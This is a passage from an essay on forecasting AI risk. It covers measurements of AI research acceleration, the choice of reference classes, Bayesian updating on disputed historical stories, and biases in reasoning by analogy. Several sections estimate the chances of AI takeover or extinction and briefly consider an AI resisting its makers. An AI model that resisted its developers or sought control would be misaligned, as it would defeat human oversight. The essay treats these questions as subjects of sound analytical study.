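Electrification is a much weaker guide to the speed of AI research than to the speed of AI adoption. A better motor did little to help engineers design the next one, whereas AI companies use their models to build new models, without waiting for customers to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly and still be wrong about how fast the technology will improve.

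### What can researchers measure directly?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon on mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

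Models do worse where success is harder to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Better data haven't settled whether change accelerates smoothly or in sudden jumps. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports faster progress on three measures of ability and no acceleration on a fourth. Two straight lines fitted the three best, with a jump up to the second line, which was two to three times steeper. The second line covers reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On any single measure, several other accelerating curves also fitted well. Garfinkel and Christiano could have much the same argument about these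 data, even though the figures aren't guesses.

METR has also studied whether AI is speeding up AI research, the most important part of the feedback in Davidson's argument. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

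The current speed-up is better established than its cause. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check how METR reached its conclusions.

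According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in AI's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

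The reports from Anthropic and DeepMind don't necessarily conflict. If research is getting harder, AI may be doing a lot of useful work just to keep progress at its old pace. The two companies also measure progress with different indexes.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) uses METR's findings to reassess the feedback he described in 2021. He now thinks better models add much more to research labour than he had believed. Progress also roughly doubled although computing power was growing no faster than before, which counts against the view of some economists that a shortage of computing power would cancel the benefit of extra labour. But the shortage could still matter later. Davidson concludes that whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research "still could go either way".

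These measurements are far better evidence than ancient population figures of how fast AI is improving and whether it helps to build its successors. They don't show how quickly other industries will reorganise around it or whether wages will keep up with output. The histories of electrification and British wages remain useful for those questions, despite their limits.

We also can't tell from measurement alone how long a trend will last. Von Foerster's figures for his own time were fairly good, and the population growth rate had been rising. It peaked eight years after he published, and by 2020 it had fallen by half.

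## Which reference class should a forecast use?

AI belongs to several reference classes. It is a general-purpose technology like electricity, a commercial product, an invention that frightens some experts, and perhaps one day a newcomer more capable than the species already here, as humans were when they encountered mammoths. The base rates of disaster in these classes range from almost zero to more than half. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between them the reference class problem.

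The English logician John Venn described the problem of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is English and has tuberculosis. Both statistics could be true, but they would lead his doctor to opposite conclusions about whether he should live there.

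Figures for English people with tuberculosis would help, but Smith's age, occupation and family history could each change the answer again. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The cases in a narrower class are more alike, but there are fewer of them, and the class of superintelligent AIs has no members.

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every theory of probability that gives any guidance, not only those that define probability as a frequency. Some theories define probability by counting equally possible outcomes, and someone has to decide which outcomes those are. Others define it as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, which requires deciding which features of the set-up matter. Theories that treat probability as a person's degree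 of belief avoid the problem if they accept any consistent set of beliefs, but then they give no advice about what to believe. If they require beliefs to follow the statistics, the believer still has to choose which statistics to use.

Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to some condition. For example, Smith's chance of reaching 61 given that he is English differs from his chance given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his chance independent of any condition. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that, whatever probability is, the real difficulty is deciding which objective facts should constrain a person's beliefs. A forecast of "the probability that AI kills everyone" is therefore incomplete until the forecaster says what it is conditional on.

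### Where did the outside view come from?

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noticed that planners tend to study the details of their own project and neglect how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had made this mistake himself on a team in Israel that was writing a school course and expected to finish within about two and a half years. A curriculum expert on the team then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years to finish.

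In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called these two approaches the inside view and the outside view. They wrote that when both are applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate", a line Freitas-Groff quotes.

Robin Hanson, whose model of jumps in economic growth appeared in the previous section, applied the outside view to AI in a 2008 online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky thought an AI able to improve itself might quickly overtake everyone else. Hanson treated AI as a possible successor to farming and industry and expected many competitors to share the gains, as they had before. Yudkowsky replied that the same human brain had produced both earlier jumps, so they were a poor guide to a change in the mind itself. He accepted the outside view for new cases produced by the same process as the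 old ones, such as another student's estimate of when an essay will be finished.

Yudkowsky later complained that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. Arguments that rely on the outside view often become what forecasters call reference class tennis. One person compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, another with failed prophecies of the end of the world, and a third with the arrival of humans in Australia. To choose between these comparisons, they have to argue about what AI is like, which they had hoped to avoid by using the outside view.

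In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) proposed giving up the term "outside view". He had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and merely feeling that a claim sounded like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. His lists of what people called the outside view and what they called the inside view both included the same model of when advanced AI would arrive. He worried that people were trusting all these methods because one of them had a good reputation.

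He also rejected the idea that people must rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AI take off. He thought the lack of past cases was a reason not to rely on it, since the method works best when there are many. By his definitions, a reference class needs more cases than an analogy and a closer resemblance between them, so his own essay on Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso offers only an analogy.

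One reviewer thought a permanent ban went too far and that people could ask each other what they meant. Another reader still found the two terms useful for distinguishing arguments based on patterns from arguments based on mechanisms, but agreed that calling Hanson's growth model an outside view had made it sound stronger than it was. Kokotajlo stood by the ban. He was right that a claim about a base rate should come with a list of cases, whether or not people keep the phrase.

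### Freitas-Groff's estimates

Freitas-Groff thought reference class tennis was less damaging than critics supposed, because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of their rates is informative, and a reader can see which class a high or low estimate depends on. In his 2023 exercise, he calculated rates for six classes, five of which gave an estimate of the probability of extinction within fifty years.

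| Reference class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other species after a more capable one appears | 0–67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and engineered disease | 0–0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Defective cars, drugs and meat | Near 0–58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0–0.1% | 0.07% | 0.14% |

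He gave the most weight to the species, then to the known threats, and far less to the rest. He had good reason to distrust the figures for products, because the highest is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years. That share rises when regulators become more careful, and very few of the defects kill anybody. He described his attempt to extrapolate from a handful of deadly AI incidents as fitting a square peg into a round hole.

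Using the same classes and weights, his combined probability of extinction was about 4% with an arithmetic mean and about 0.03% with a geometric mean. If two classes give 10% and 0.001%, for example, their arithmetic mean is 5%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.1%. Forecasters disagree about which mean is better for combining probabilities, and in his forecast the choice changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred.

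He estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI might control by using the land that humans occupy, the assets of governments and corporations, the work that machines might automate, and the proportion of major inventions that transformed society. His combined averages were 16% and 26%, and he was surprised that they were so much higher than his figures for extinction. Part of the gap arises because an AI that runs factories on its owners' behalf would count towards control.

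At least two of his averages must be wrong, because they fall outside the ranges they are meant to summarize. His geometric mean for existing AI systems is above the top of its range, and his arithmetic mean for AI's share of the economy, 30.5%, is below the lowest figure in its range, 34.3%. The first error hardly matters, because he gave that class little weight, but correcting the second would raise his estimate of AI control. He described the exercise as rough, and the wide ranges he reported (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, and 5% to 60% for control) summarize it more fairly than any average.

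### How much depends on the list?

The number of past inventions that count as threatening depends on how they are defined and grouped. Freitas-Groff went through Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could imagine a route to catastrophe on the scale of extinction. He found about 81 when he counted them separately and about 9 when he grouped them into distinct categories. He also estimated that about 7 past inventions would have seemed threatening if they had resembled today's emerging technologies.

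His formula, 0.5/(*n* + 1), gives a risk of about 0.6% for a list of 81 inventions, 5% for a list of 9 and about 6% for a list of 7, although all three lists describe the same history.

The assumption behind the formula affects the result less than the choice of list does. If he had assumed at the start that every possible rate was equally likely, the formula would have been 1/(*n* + 2), which roughly doubles each result, whereas changing the list alters the result tenfold. Someone who counted only nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would get 17%, and someone who added hundreds of harmless gadgets could make the risk look tiny.

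A short list of inventions that humanity survived also rules out very little. Even if each invention had a 48% chance of killing everyone, humanity would have about a 1% chance of surviving seven of them.

Freitas-Groff faced the same choice with species. He took 50% as the share of large mammal species that died out after humans arrived. But he knew of no other ape that had caused extinctions, so he also divided the 50% by the eight great ape species to get 6.25%, and by about 450 primate species to get 0.11%.

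Including the other apes makes some sense. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled what happened to them. Being cleverer than another species is not enough to control its fate. Still, 6.25% is the average for a randomly chosen great ape, and people worry about superintelligence because it would be more capable than humans. Freitas-Groff acknowledged that the exceptional species, humans, was also the most intelligent, so the danger could be greater than his average suggests.

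He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. If it spread at the speed of a biological species, it would capture almost nothing in its first fifty years, but if the amount of computation mattered instead, it could get through the equivalent of human history in that time. He couldn't determine from the history of mammals which was right, and he gave the two possibilities equal weight when estimating control of resources, which cut his species estimate from 12% to 6%.

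### What do one-sided lists leave out?

Freitas-Groff at least tried to count the cases in which nothing happened. Most writers who appeal to history don't, and the effect of leaving these cases out is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose experts warned of disaster from 40 of 100 new technologies, and 10 of the 100 caused a disaster.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
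| Experts warned | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| No warning | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Six of the 40 warnings came true, a rate of 15%. A writer who is worried about AI might describe only those six, and a sceptic might describe only the 34 that failed. Either would be selecting on the outcome, and readers might conclude that such warnings are nearly always right in the first case, or nearly always wrong in the second.

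To tell whether the warnings were informative, we need to compare that figure with the rate for technologies that nobody warned about. In this example, 4 in 60 of those, or about 7%, led to disaster. Technologies that people warned about were therefore roughly twice as likely to lead to disaster, even though most of the warnings were false.

The 56 technologies that caused neither alarm nor harm are the hardest to collect, because few people write books about them. Deciding which ones to include also requires judgement. Counting a new kind of zip fastener, for example, would lower the estimated risk of an unfeared technology but make the comparison less relevant to AI.

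### How often do great catastrophes happen?

A forecaster can avoid listing every non-event by counting disasters per year, because years without a disaster then count as the non-events. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt did this in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. He found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Seventeen of them killed at least 1% within a decade, and 11 of those 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% a year.

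Among the larger disasters, frequency was roughly inversely proportional to death toll, so a disaster that killed 10% of humanity would be a tenth as likely as one that killed 1%. That gives it a probability of 0.2% a year, or about 5% over 25 years.

These rates begin in 1500, so unlike most of the history in this debate, they don't depend on disputed questions such as how many people died in the Justinianic Plague or why the Maya left their cities. But there are only 11 events, so chance alone leaves the true rate uncertain, between about 1% and 4% a year. Many early disasters are probably missing, since the recorded rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. It is also unclear where one event ends and another begins. The list of 85 includes the Taiping Rebellion, a civil war in nineteenth-century China, twice, once as a war and once as a famine.

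The pattern can't extend to extinction. If it did, a disaster that killed everyone would happen about every 5,000 years, but Steinhardt reports from the fossil record that a species typically lasts about a million years.

Steinhardt then adjusted for AI. No new technology had directly caused a catastrophe on his list, which he counted in AI's favour. But organisms that copied themselves and adapted quickly had caused great losses among people or other species, as had groups of humans who coordinated to take land or power. He thought AI could do all of this, and expected it to add ten percentage points to the 5% risk over 25 years. Two-thirds of his 15% total therefore comes from a judgement about AI rather than the historical count. He was open about this, and his method usefully shows readers how much of the estimate rests on history.

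Steinhardt also wondered whether years were the right unit. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous nineteen centuries. If disasters came at a steady rate per doubling, they should now be far more frequent per decade than before. He saw no sign of such an increase but hadn't tested for it properly.

### Is there any suitable class for AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that none of these classes can justify a numerical estimate of AI risk. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that every forecast involves some choice of class, so AI's uniqueness is "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which insurers can tolerate. A Greek exit from the euro would have been unprecedented,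 but forecasters could compare it with other countries' exits from international agreements. They consider human extinction from AI far more unusual than that, and say that extinct animals and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that threatened humanity, but scientists can soundly estimate the risk of one because they have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls with size, and can calculate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI.

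A forecaster's track record doesn't solve the problem either, because someone who is good at predicting elections may be bad at predicting extinctions. It is also hard to tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare a perfect forecaster with one who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart reliably.

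Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion applies only to government. They don't object to companies or academics making such forecasts, but they think a state that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify its reasons to those who disagree. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that probabilities are useful even without a clear reference class, partly because they let people say what they expect more precisely. She works for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she has an interest in the question. She is right that "10%" is clearer than "a real possibility", but without a clear reference class it is still a guess, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain that officials forget this.

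Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay pointed out a more serious problem, which is that it is unclear how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. A government that does nothing is also acting on a view of how likely disaster is.

Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in a reference class with electricity, the car and the internet, as Derek Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a change can arrive gradually and still be different in kind from anything before it. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that they use electricity to predict how quickly organisations will adopt AI, not to calculate a chance of extinction, but then the comparison gives no reason to worry less about extinction.

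### When is "AI is different" a fair answer?

Many people who fear AI also reject the historical classes, because they think AI will be so much more capable than anything before it that earlier cases don't apply. *But AI is Different* (2026), an essay that a blogger posted for an unnamed friend, calls this premise self-sealing. Believers can answer a base rate by saying that superintelligence is outside the sample, and an obstacle by saying that enough intelligence will find a way round it. Because nobody has specified the future system in detail, they can also say it differs from any comparison in whatever way suits their argument. The essay says this is why informed people's estimates of the risk differ so widely.

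The criticism is fair when the only difference anyone names is "enough intelligence", but much weaker when the difference is specific. For example, Steinhardt claims that an AI can copy itself and coordinate in large groups. Researchers can look for these properties in existing systems and could find evidence against the claims.

The essay also breaks its own rule by making a claim about a base rate, that abstract arguments of this sort have a poor forecasting record, without giving a count. Its main example is the Russian revolutionaries, who argued for years about the working class and Russia's uniqueness but overlooked what turned out to matter for economic growth. This is a single case, and it was chosen because the arguments failed. Molina and Rowland's warning about the ozone layer also began as a theoretical argument, and it was right, although they had laboratory chemistry to build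 on.

The essay argues that people could control AI because they have controlled coerced populations for millennia. But that reference class also includes failures, such as Haiti, where enslaved people rose up in 1791 and had won independence by 1804.

A commenter, who says it is an AI agent and so has a stake in the matter, replied that if AI is too unfamiliar for anyone to be sure it differs from past cases, no one can be sure it resembles them either. Another commenter gave the example that electricity and television not automating all mental work is a poor reason to think AI won't, because there is an obvious way AI could do it and there never was one for television.

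The same test can help a forecaster choose a class. The past cases should share whatever would produce the outcome, so different questions about AI need different classes. Factories that installed electric motors are a fair comparison for hospitals that adopt AI, because both have to reorganise their work. That comparison has little bearing on whether an AI would resist its makers. It also helps to write down the rule for including cases before looking at how they ended, and to repeat the calculation with a second list that an opponent would accept. If the two lists give 0.6% and 6%, the forecaster should report that range.

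The available reference classes allow a very wide range of estimates of extinction risk, but they don't support all of them equally. None of Freitas-Groff's classes gives a figure above 67%, so anyone who puts the risk at 90% is relying on arguments about AI itself. Someone who puts it at a few in a million can cite asteroids and exploding stars, but needs a reason to think that a superintelligence would be more like an asteroid than like a new species.

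## How far should a contested story move a forecast?

A forecaster can start from a base rate. Most writers on AI then add particular stories from history, some of which may be false. Probability theory has one rule for revising a forecast when the evidence is certain and another for when it is uncertain.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the probability of a hypothesis H once we learn that some evidence E is true:

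P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The vertical bar means "if". The rule is simpler in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. To revise the odds, multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(E|H) / P(E|not H)

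*Bayes' Theorem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) uses American death records as an example. About 0.9% of Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year. Of those who died, 57% were 75 or older, compared with 5.6% of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, so learning that someone was at least 75 raises the probability of their having died that year from 0.9% to 8.2%.

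Nobody has records like these for AI, so the numbers here are invented. Let H be the claim that AI companies will race one another into a disaster they could have foreseen, and suppose a forecaster gives it a 20% chance. Let E be the claim that a particular past society ruined itself by using up something it could see running out. Both are more likely if people are generally bad at stopping themselves, so the forecaster gives E a 60% chance if H is true and a 30% chance if H is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If the forecaster then becomes certain of E, the odds of H rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and its probability rises from 20% to 33%.

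### What if the story is in doubt?

In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for uncertain evidence. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* retells his example of a gambler who knows that a horse called Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. She looks up at a very cloudy sky. She still can't be sure that the course will be muddy, but she now thinks it more likely, so she should also think Mudrunner more likely to win. Jeffrey's rule takes an average of two forecasts, one for each possibility:

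new P(H) = r × P(H|E) + (1 − r) × P(H|not E)

Here r is the probability that the event happened as told. In the invented example, the probability of H is 33% if the story is true and 12.5% if it is false.

| Probability that the story is true (r) | New forecast for H |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 36% | 20% |
| 10% | 15% |
| 0% | 12.5% |

A 36% chance that the story is true leaves the forecast unchanged, because the forecaster's starting assumptions already imply that figure (60% of 20%, plus 30% of 80%). An even split among historians therefore supports H slightly, because 50% is higher than the forecaster had assumed.

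The rule works only if the historical dispute bears on H through E alone. Research on Easter Island doesn't meet this condition, because it cast doubt on the population crash but also showed that people went on farming after the forest had gone, which is separate evidence that a society can adapt. If the story is false, many different pasts are still possible, and some are more reassuring than others. A forecaster can give each version of events its own probability, make a forecast for each, and average the forecasts using those probabilities as weights.

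The value of r should reflect all the historical evidence, but it is also easy to mistake for the strength of the latest study. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) contrasts Jeffrey's rule, which corrects an earlier belief, with Judea Pearl's rule, which combines new evidence with the earlier belief. Suppose a study's result is four times as likely if the story is true as if it is false. If the story had a 5% chance of being true before the study, r should now be about 17%. Someone who read the four-to-one ratio as 80% support would wrongly set r at 80%. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) reports experiments in which this kind of misreading led to vastly different results.

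The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg found that Jeffrey's rule can't reverse an update when the evidence behind it is later undermined, because the rule changes a probability without recording why. For example, someone who sees what looks like a red jelly bean and becomes more confident that it is red should become less confident again after learning that the lighting was tricky. A forecaster could have the same problem with the radiocarbon dates from Rapa Nui, by raising r when a study found population declines and only later hearing that the method can create false ones. Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, adds that updating repeatedly by the rule isn't always safe even when its main condition holds. It is better to set r again from all the evidence than to keep adjusting the forecast one study at a time.

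### If the story counted in favour, its refutation counts against

Before anyone checks the story, the forecaster expects a 36% chance that the forecast will end up at 33% and a 64% chance that it will end up at 12.5%. The weighted average of those outcomes is 20%, the same as the starting forecast. This average must always equal the starting forecast, so if learning that a story is true would raise the forecast, learning that it is false must lower it.

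Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrates it with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but they also treated a good life as proof, because they said witches pretend to be virtuous. If a good life was evidence of witchcraft, a wicked one had to be evidence of innocence.

People who tell stories about AI can make the same mistake less obviously. Suppose a writer was 90% sure of the crash on Easter Island and raised a forecast from 20% to 31% because of it. If the genome study reduces that confidence to 10%, the forecast should fall to 15%, below the original 20%. A writer who drops the example but stays at 31% is still relying on it. If losing confidence in the story wouldn't lower the forecast at all, the writer had no reason to raise it because of the story. The same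 applies to a sceptic who became more confident that AI is safe after reading that Bavarian doctors expected trains to cause brain disease.

The two changes need not be the same size. In the example, the story can add 13 points but refuting it can subtract only 7.5, because the forecaster already thought it was more likely false than true. If ten other well-documented cases support the same claim, the story may add almost nothing to the forecast, so refuting it would lower the forecast very little. Refuting a story that a writer used purely as an illustration should not change the forecast, because the story was never evidence.

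When a story has lost its support but nobody has disproved it, as with the story of the giant Soviet nail, r goes back to about where it stood before anyone told the story, and so does the forecast. The forecast should fall below that starting point only when there is positive evidence against the event, such as the evidence against a crash on Easter Island.

### Why many examples may add little

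Suppose a writer has ten stories, each with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the stories are independent, their ratios multiply to 1,024, and a forecast of 20% rises to 99.6%. Ten anecdotes don't justify that much confidence, and the mistake is usually assuming that they are independent.

Anthropologists have known about this problem since 1888, when Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies and Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent. Neighbouring peoples borrow from one another, so ten societies may share a custom that arose only once. The conquests by Cortés and Pizarro aren't independent either, since Pizarro could copy Cortés. Sometimes we know about separate events through the same source, as with the growth estimates that all draw on one atlas of population.

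A common formula gives the number of independent cases that a set of related ones is worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases and ρ is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent cases, and a thousand would count as slightly less than two. Counting the ten stories as 1.8 raises the forecast to a little under 50% instead of 99.6%. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the problem more generally and found that the upper limits on what dependent sources can add "tend to be remarkably low".

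The formula is only a rough guide for history. It was designed for averaging equally good estimates of one number, with the same correlation between every pair. Conquests and famines aren't estimates of one number, and nobody has measured how correlated they are, so 0.5 is a guess. The formula also can't correct a bias that all the cases share, such as the bias from a writer looking only for disasters.

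That kind of search can make even true and unrelated stories nearly worthless as evidence. Imagine a pattern that appears in 1% of past societies if H is true and in 0.5% if H is false. Finding it in a society picked at random has a likelihood ratio of 2. But a writer who looks through 1,000 societies for an example is almost certain to find one if H is true, and has a 99.3% chance of finding one if H is false. The likelihood ratio of "the writer found an example" is therefore about 1.007. Readers of a catalogue like Miller's are mostly in the second situation, because they see examples that the writer searched for. They would learn much more if he reported how many cases he looked at and how many fitted.

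### Is a true story relevant to AI?

Even if historians settled every dispute about a story, it might not be relevant to AI. The collapse of the Newfoundland cod fishery is undisputed, but it would almost certainly have happened whether or not AI is going to kill everyone, so its likelihood ratio as evidence about human extinction is close to 1.

*Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference* (Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter, 2019) examines how evidence about one thing can support a claim about another. Its example is an antiviral drug that doctors have tested only on rats. Success in rats supports the claim that the drug will work in people if the two immune systems share some relevant structure, X. The model comes from the philosopher Radin Dardashti and his colleagues, who showed that it requires that we are unsure whether X is present, that X makes success more likely in both rats and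 people, and that the test results are good evidence about rats. The model also assumes that rats and people are connected only through X.

For the conquest of Mexico, X might be a general tendency for small groups with better technology to gain control of much larger societies. Suppose X has a 50% chance of being real, and the conquest, as Kokotajlo tells it, is 80% likely if X is real and 20% likely if it isn't. The story is then strong evidence for X. How much it should raise the forecast of an AI takeover depends on how strongly X affects the chance of one. The effect is strong if a takeover is 35% likely with X and 5% likely without it, but weak if those figures are 22% and 18%. In both cases, the chance of a takeover is 20% before considering the story.

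| Probability that the story is true | Forecast with a strong link | Forecast with a weak link |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29% | 21% |
| 90% | 27% | 21% |
| 10% | 13% | 19% |

If the link is weak, even complete certainty about Mexico raises the forecast by only about one percentage point, to 22%. Further evidence about the conquistadors can't raise it above that, because 22% is the chance of takeover if X is real.

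Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter worry that the model counts too much as support. Almost any two things have something in common, even if it is only their origin in the Big Bang, so evidence about almost anything would slightly support claims about almost anything else. They also imagine a patient choosing between two drugs. One cured 80% of people in trials. The other cured 95% of rats, and doctors predict from this that it will cure 80% of people. Most patients would choose the first. The two philosophers conclude that evidence about one system should sometimes not count as support for claims about another. But the patient's choice can also be explained by doubt about the link from rats to people, and the model can give very weak evidence a likelihood ratio close to 1, such as 1.0001.

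Physicists can't measure the faint radiation that black holes are thought to emit, so they study fluids that behave in a similar way. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti et al., 2016) proves that an experiment teaches us less about black holes when we are already more confident about the physics of the fluid. A result we expected changes little. Historical cases should work the same way. We already expect large armies to defeat small ones, so Cortés's story is striking because his force seemed so small. Historians have revised that detail most, by counting his native allies. A surprising detail can move a forecast a long way, so it is the first thing to check.

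### Are these numbers false precision?

An obvious objection is that these numbers are made up. Nobody knows whether the conquest of Mexico is 80% or 50% likely under some general theory of conquest, and a forecast of 31% looks like a measurement even though it is calculated from guesses. The philosopher John Norton has challenged formal models of analogy in general because he thinks an analogy's strength depends on facts about the particular case. *Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* replies that partly formal models are broadly compatible with his view. Norton seems right that no formula can identify X, because that requires knowing enough about conquests and AI to say what they have in common.

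Historians may reason this way without using numbers. In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker argues that Bayesian probability best explains what they do. They ask whether the surviving evidence would be likely if an event had happened, and whether separate causes could have produced it just as easily. If two witnesses who never met report the same odd detail, the best explanation is usually that they saw the same thing. But a second account adds no evidence if it was copied from the first. Schwartz weakened the story of the Ottoman printing ban on these grounds, by tracing it to a single source.

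According to a review of *Our Knowledge of the Past* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Tucker accepts that historians never calculate these probabilities. They reject sources that seem too unreliable and use some of the remaining sources to corroborate others. Often they need only a rough sense that one explanation is far more probable than another. The reviewer finds this account powerful but is less convinced by what Tucker says about why historians disagree. Tucker thinks the evidence often rules out many explanations but leaves several equally probable. In such cases historians can give a forecaster only a range for r. In the first example, a range of 20% to 60% for the story would give a forecast between 17% and 25%.

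Tucker's argument supports using probability to judge whether something happened, but it doesn't help us judge whether the event is relevant to AI, which historians have no special training to assess. The invented numbers are most useful here, for finding which assumption a disagreement depends on. Suppose one forecaster is 90% sure of the usual story about Mexico and another is only 10% sure. If both think the link to AI is strong, their forecasts are 27% and 13%, and reading more about the Aztecs is worthwhile. If both think it is weak, their forecasts are 21% and 19%, and more reading would hardly help. Those conclusions hold even if the guesses change a lot, but none of the percentages is good enough to quote as an estimate of the risk.

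A writer who claims, without giving numbers, that Cortés "shows" what AI could do is still assuming that the story is true and relevant, and readers can't tell how much weight the writer has given to each assumption.

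## When does a historical analogy improve a forecast?

Anyone who forecasts from a historical analogy has to judge how closely the past case resembles the new one. Psychologists have found that irrelevant details can sway that judgement. Other experiments suggest that people forecast better when they compare several cases methodically and use a fixed rule to turn the comparison into a forecast.

### How can a comparison mislead?

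In two of the three experiments in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a professional who played in the same position.

In the third, 42 political science students gave advice on an invented crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. Some read a version that recalled the Second World War: refugees fled in boxcars, and officials held the briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the American secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. None of these details affected what the aggressor was likely to do, but students who read the first version recommended stronger intervention. Americans tend to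 remember Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, as a reason to resist aggressors early, and Vietnam as a reason to stay out.

Gilovich showed that irrelevant similarities can change people's advice, but not that they make it worse, because the samples were small and an invented crisis has no outcome to check the advice against. A writer on AI can easily introduce such similarities by accident. For example, saying that an AI "lands" in an unsuspecting world and "recruits allies" makes it sound like Cortés before the writer has given any reason to think the two are alike.

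Experts tend to judge the past by the theories they already hold, so knowing more history doesn't remove the problem. Tetlock (1998) found that experts tended to reject claims that events had almost turned out differently when those claims threatened their theories, but to accept them when they excused a failed forecast by letting the experts say they had almost been right. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that professional observers of world politics were more likely to deny that events could easily have gone another way if they explained history by general laws and disliked leaving questions open.

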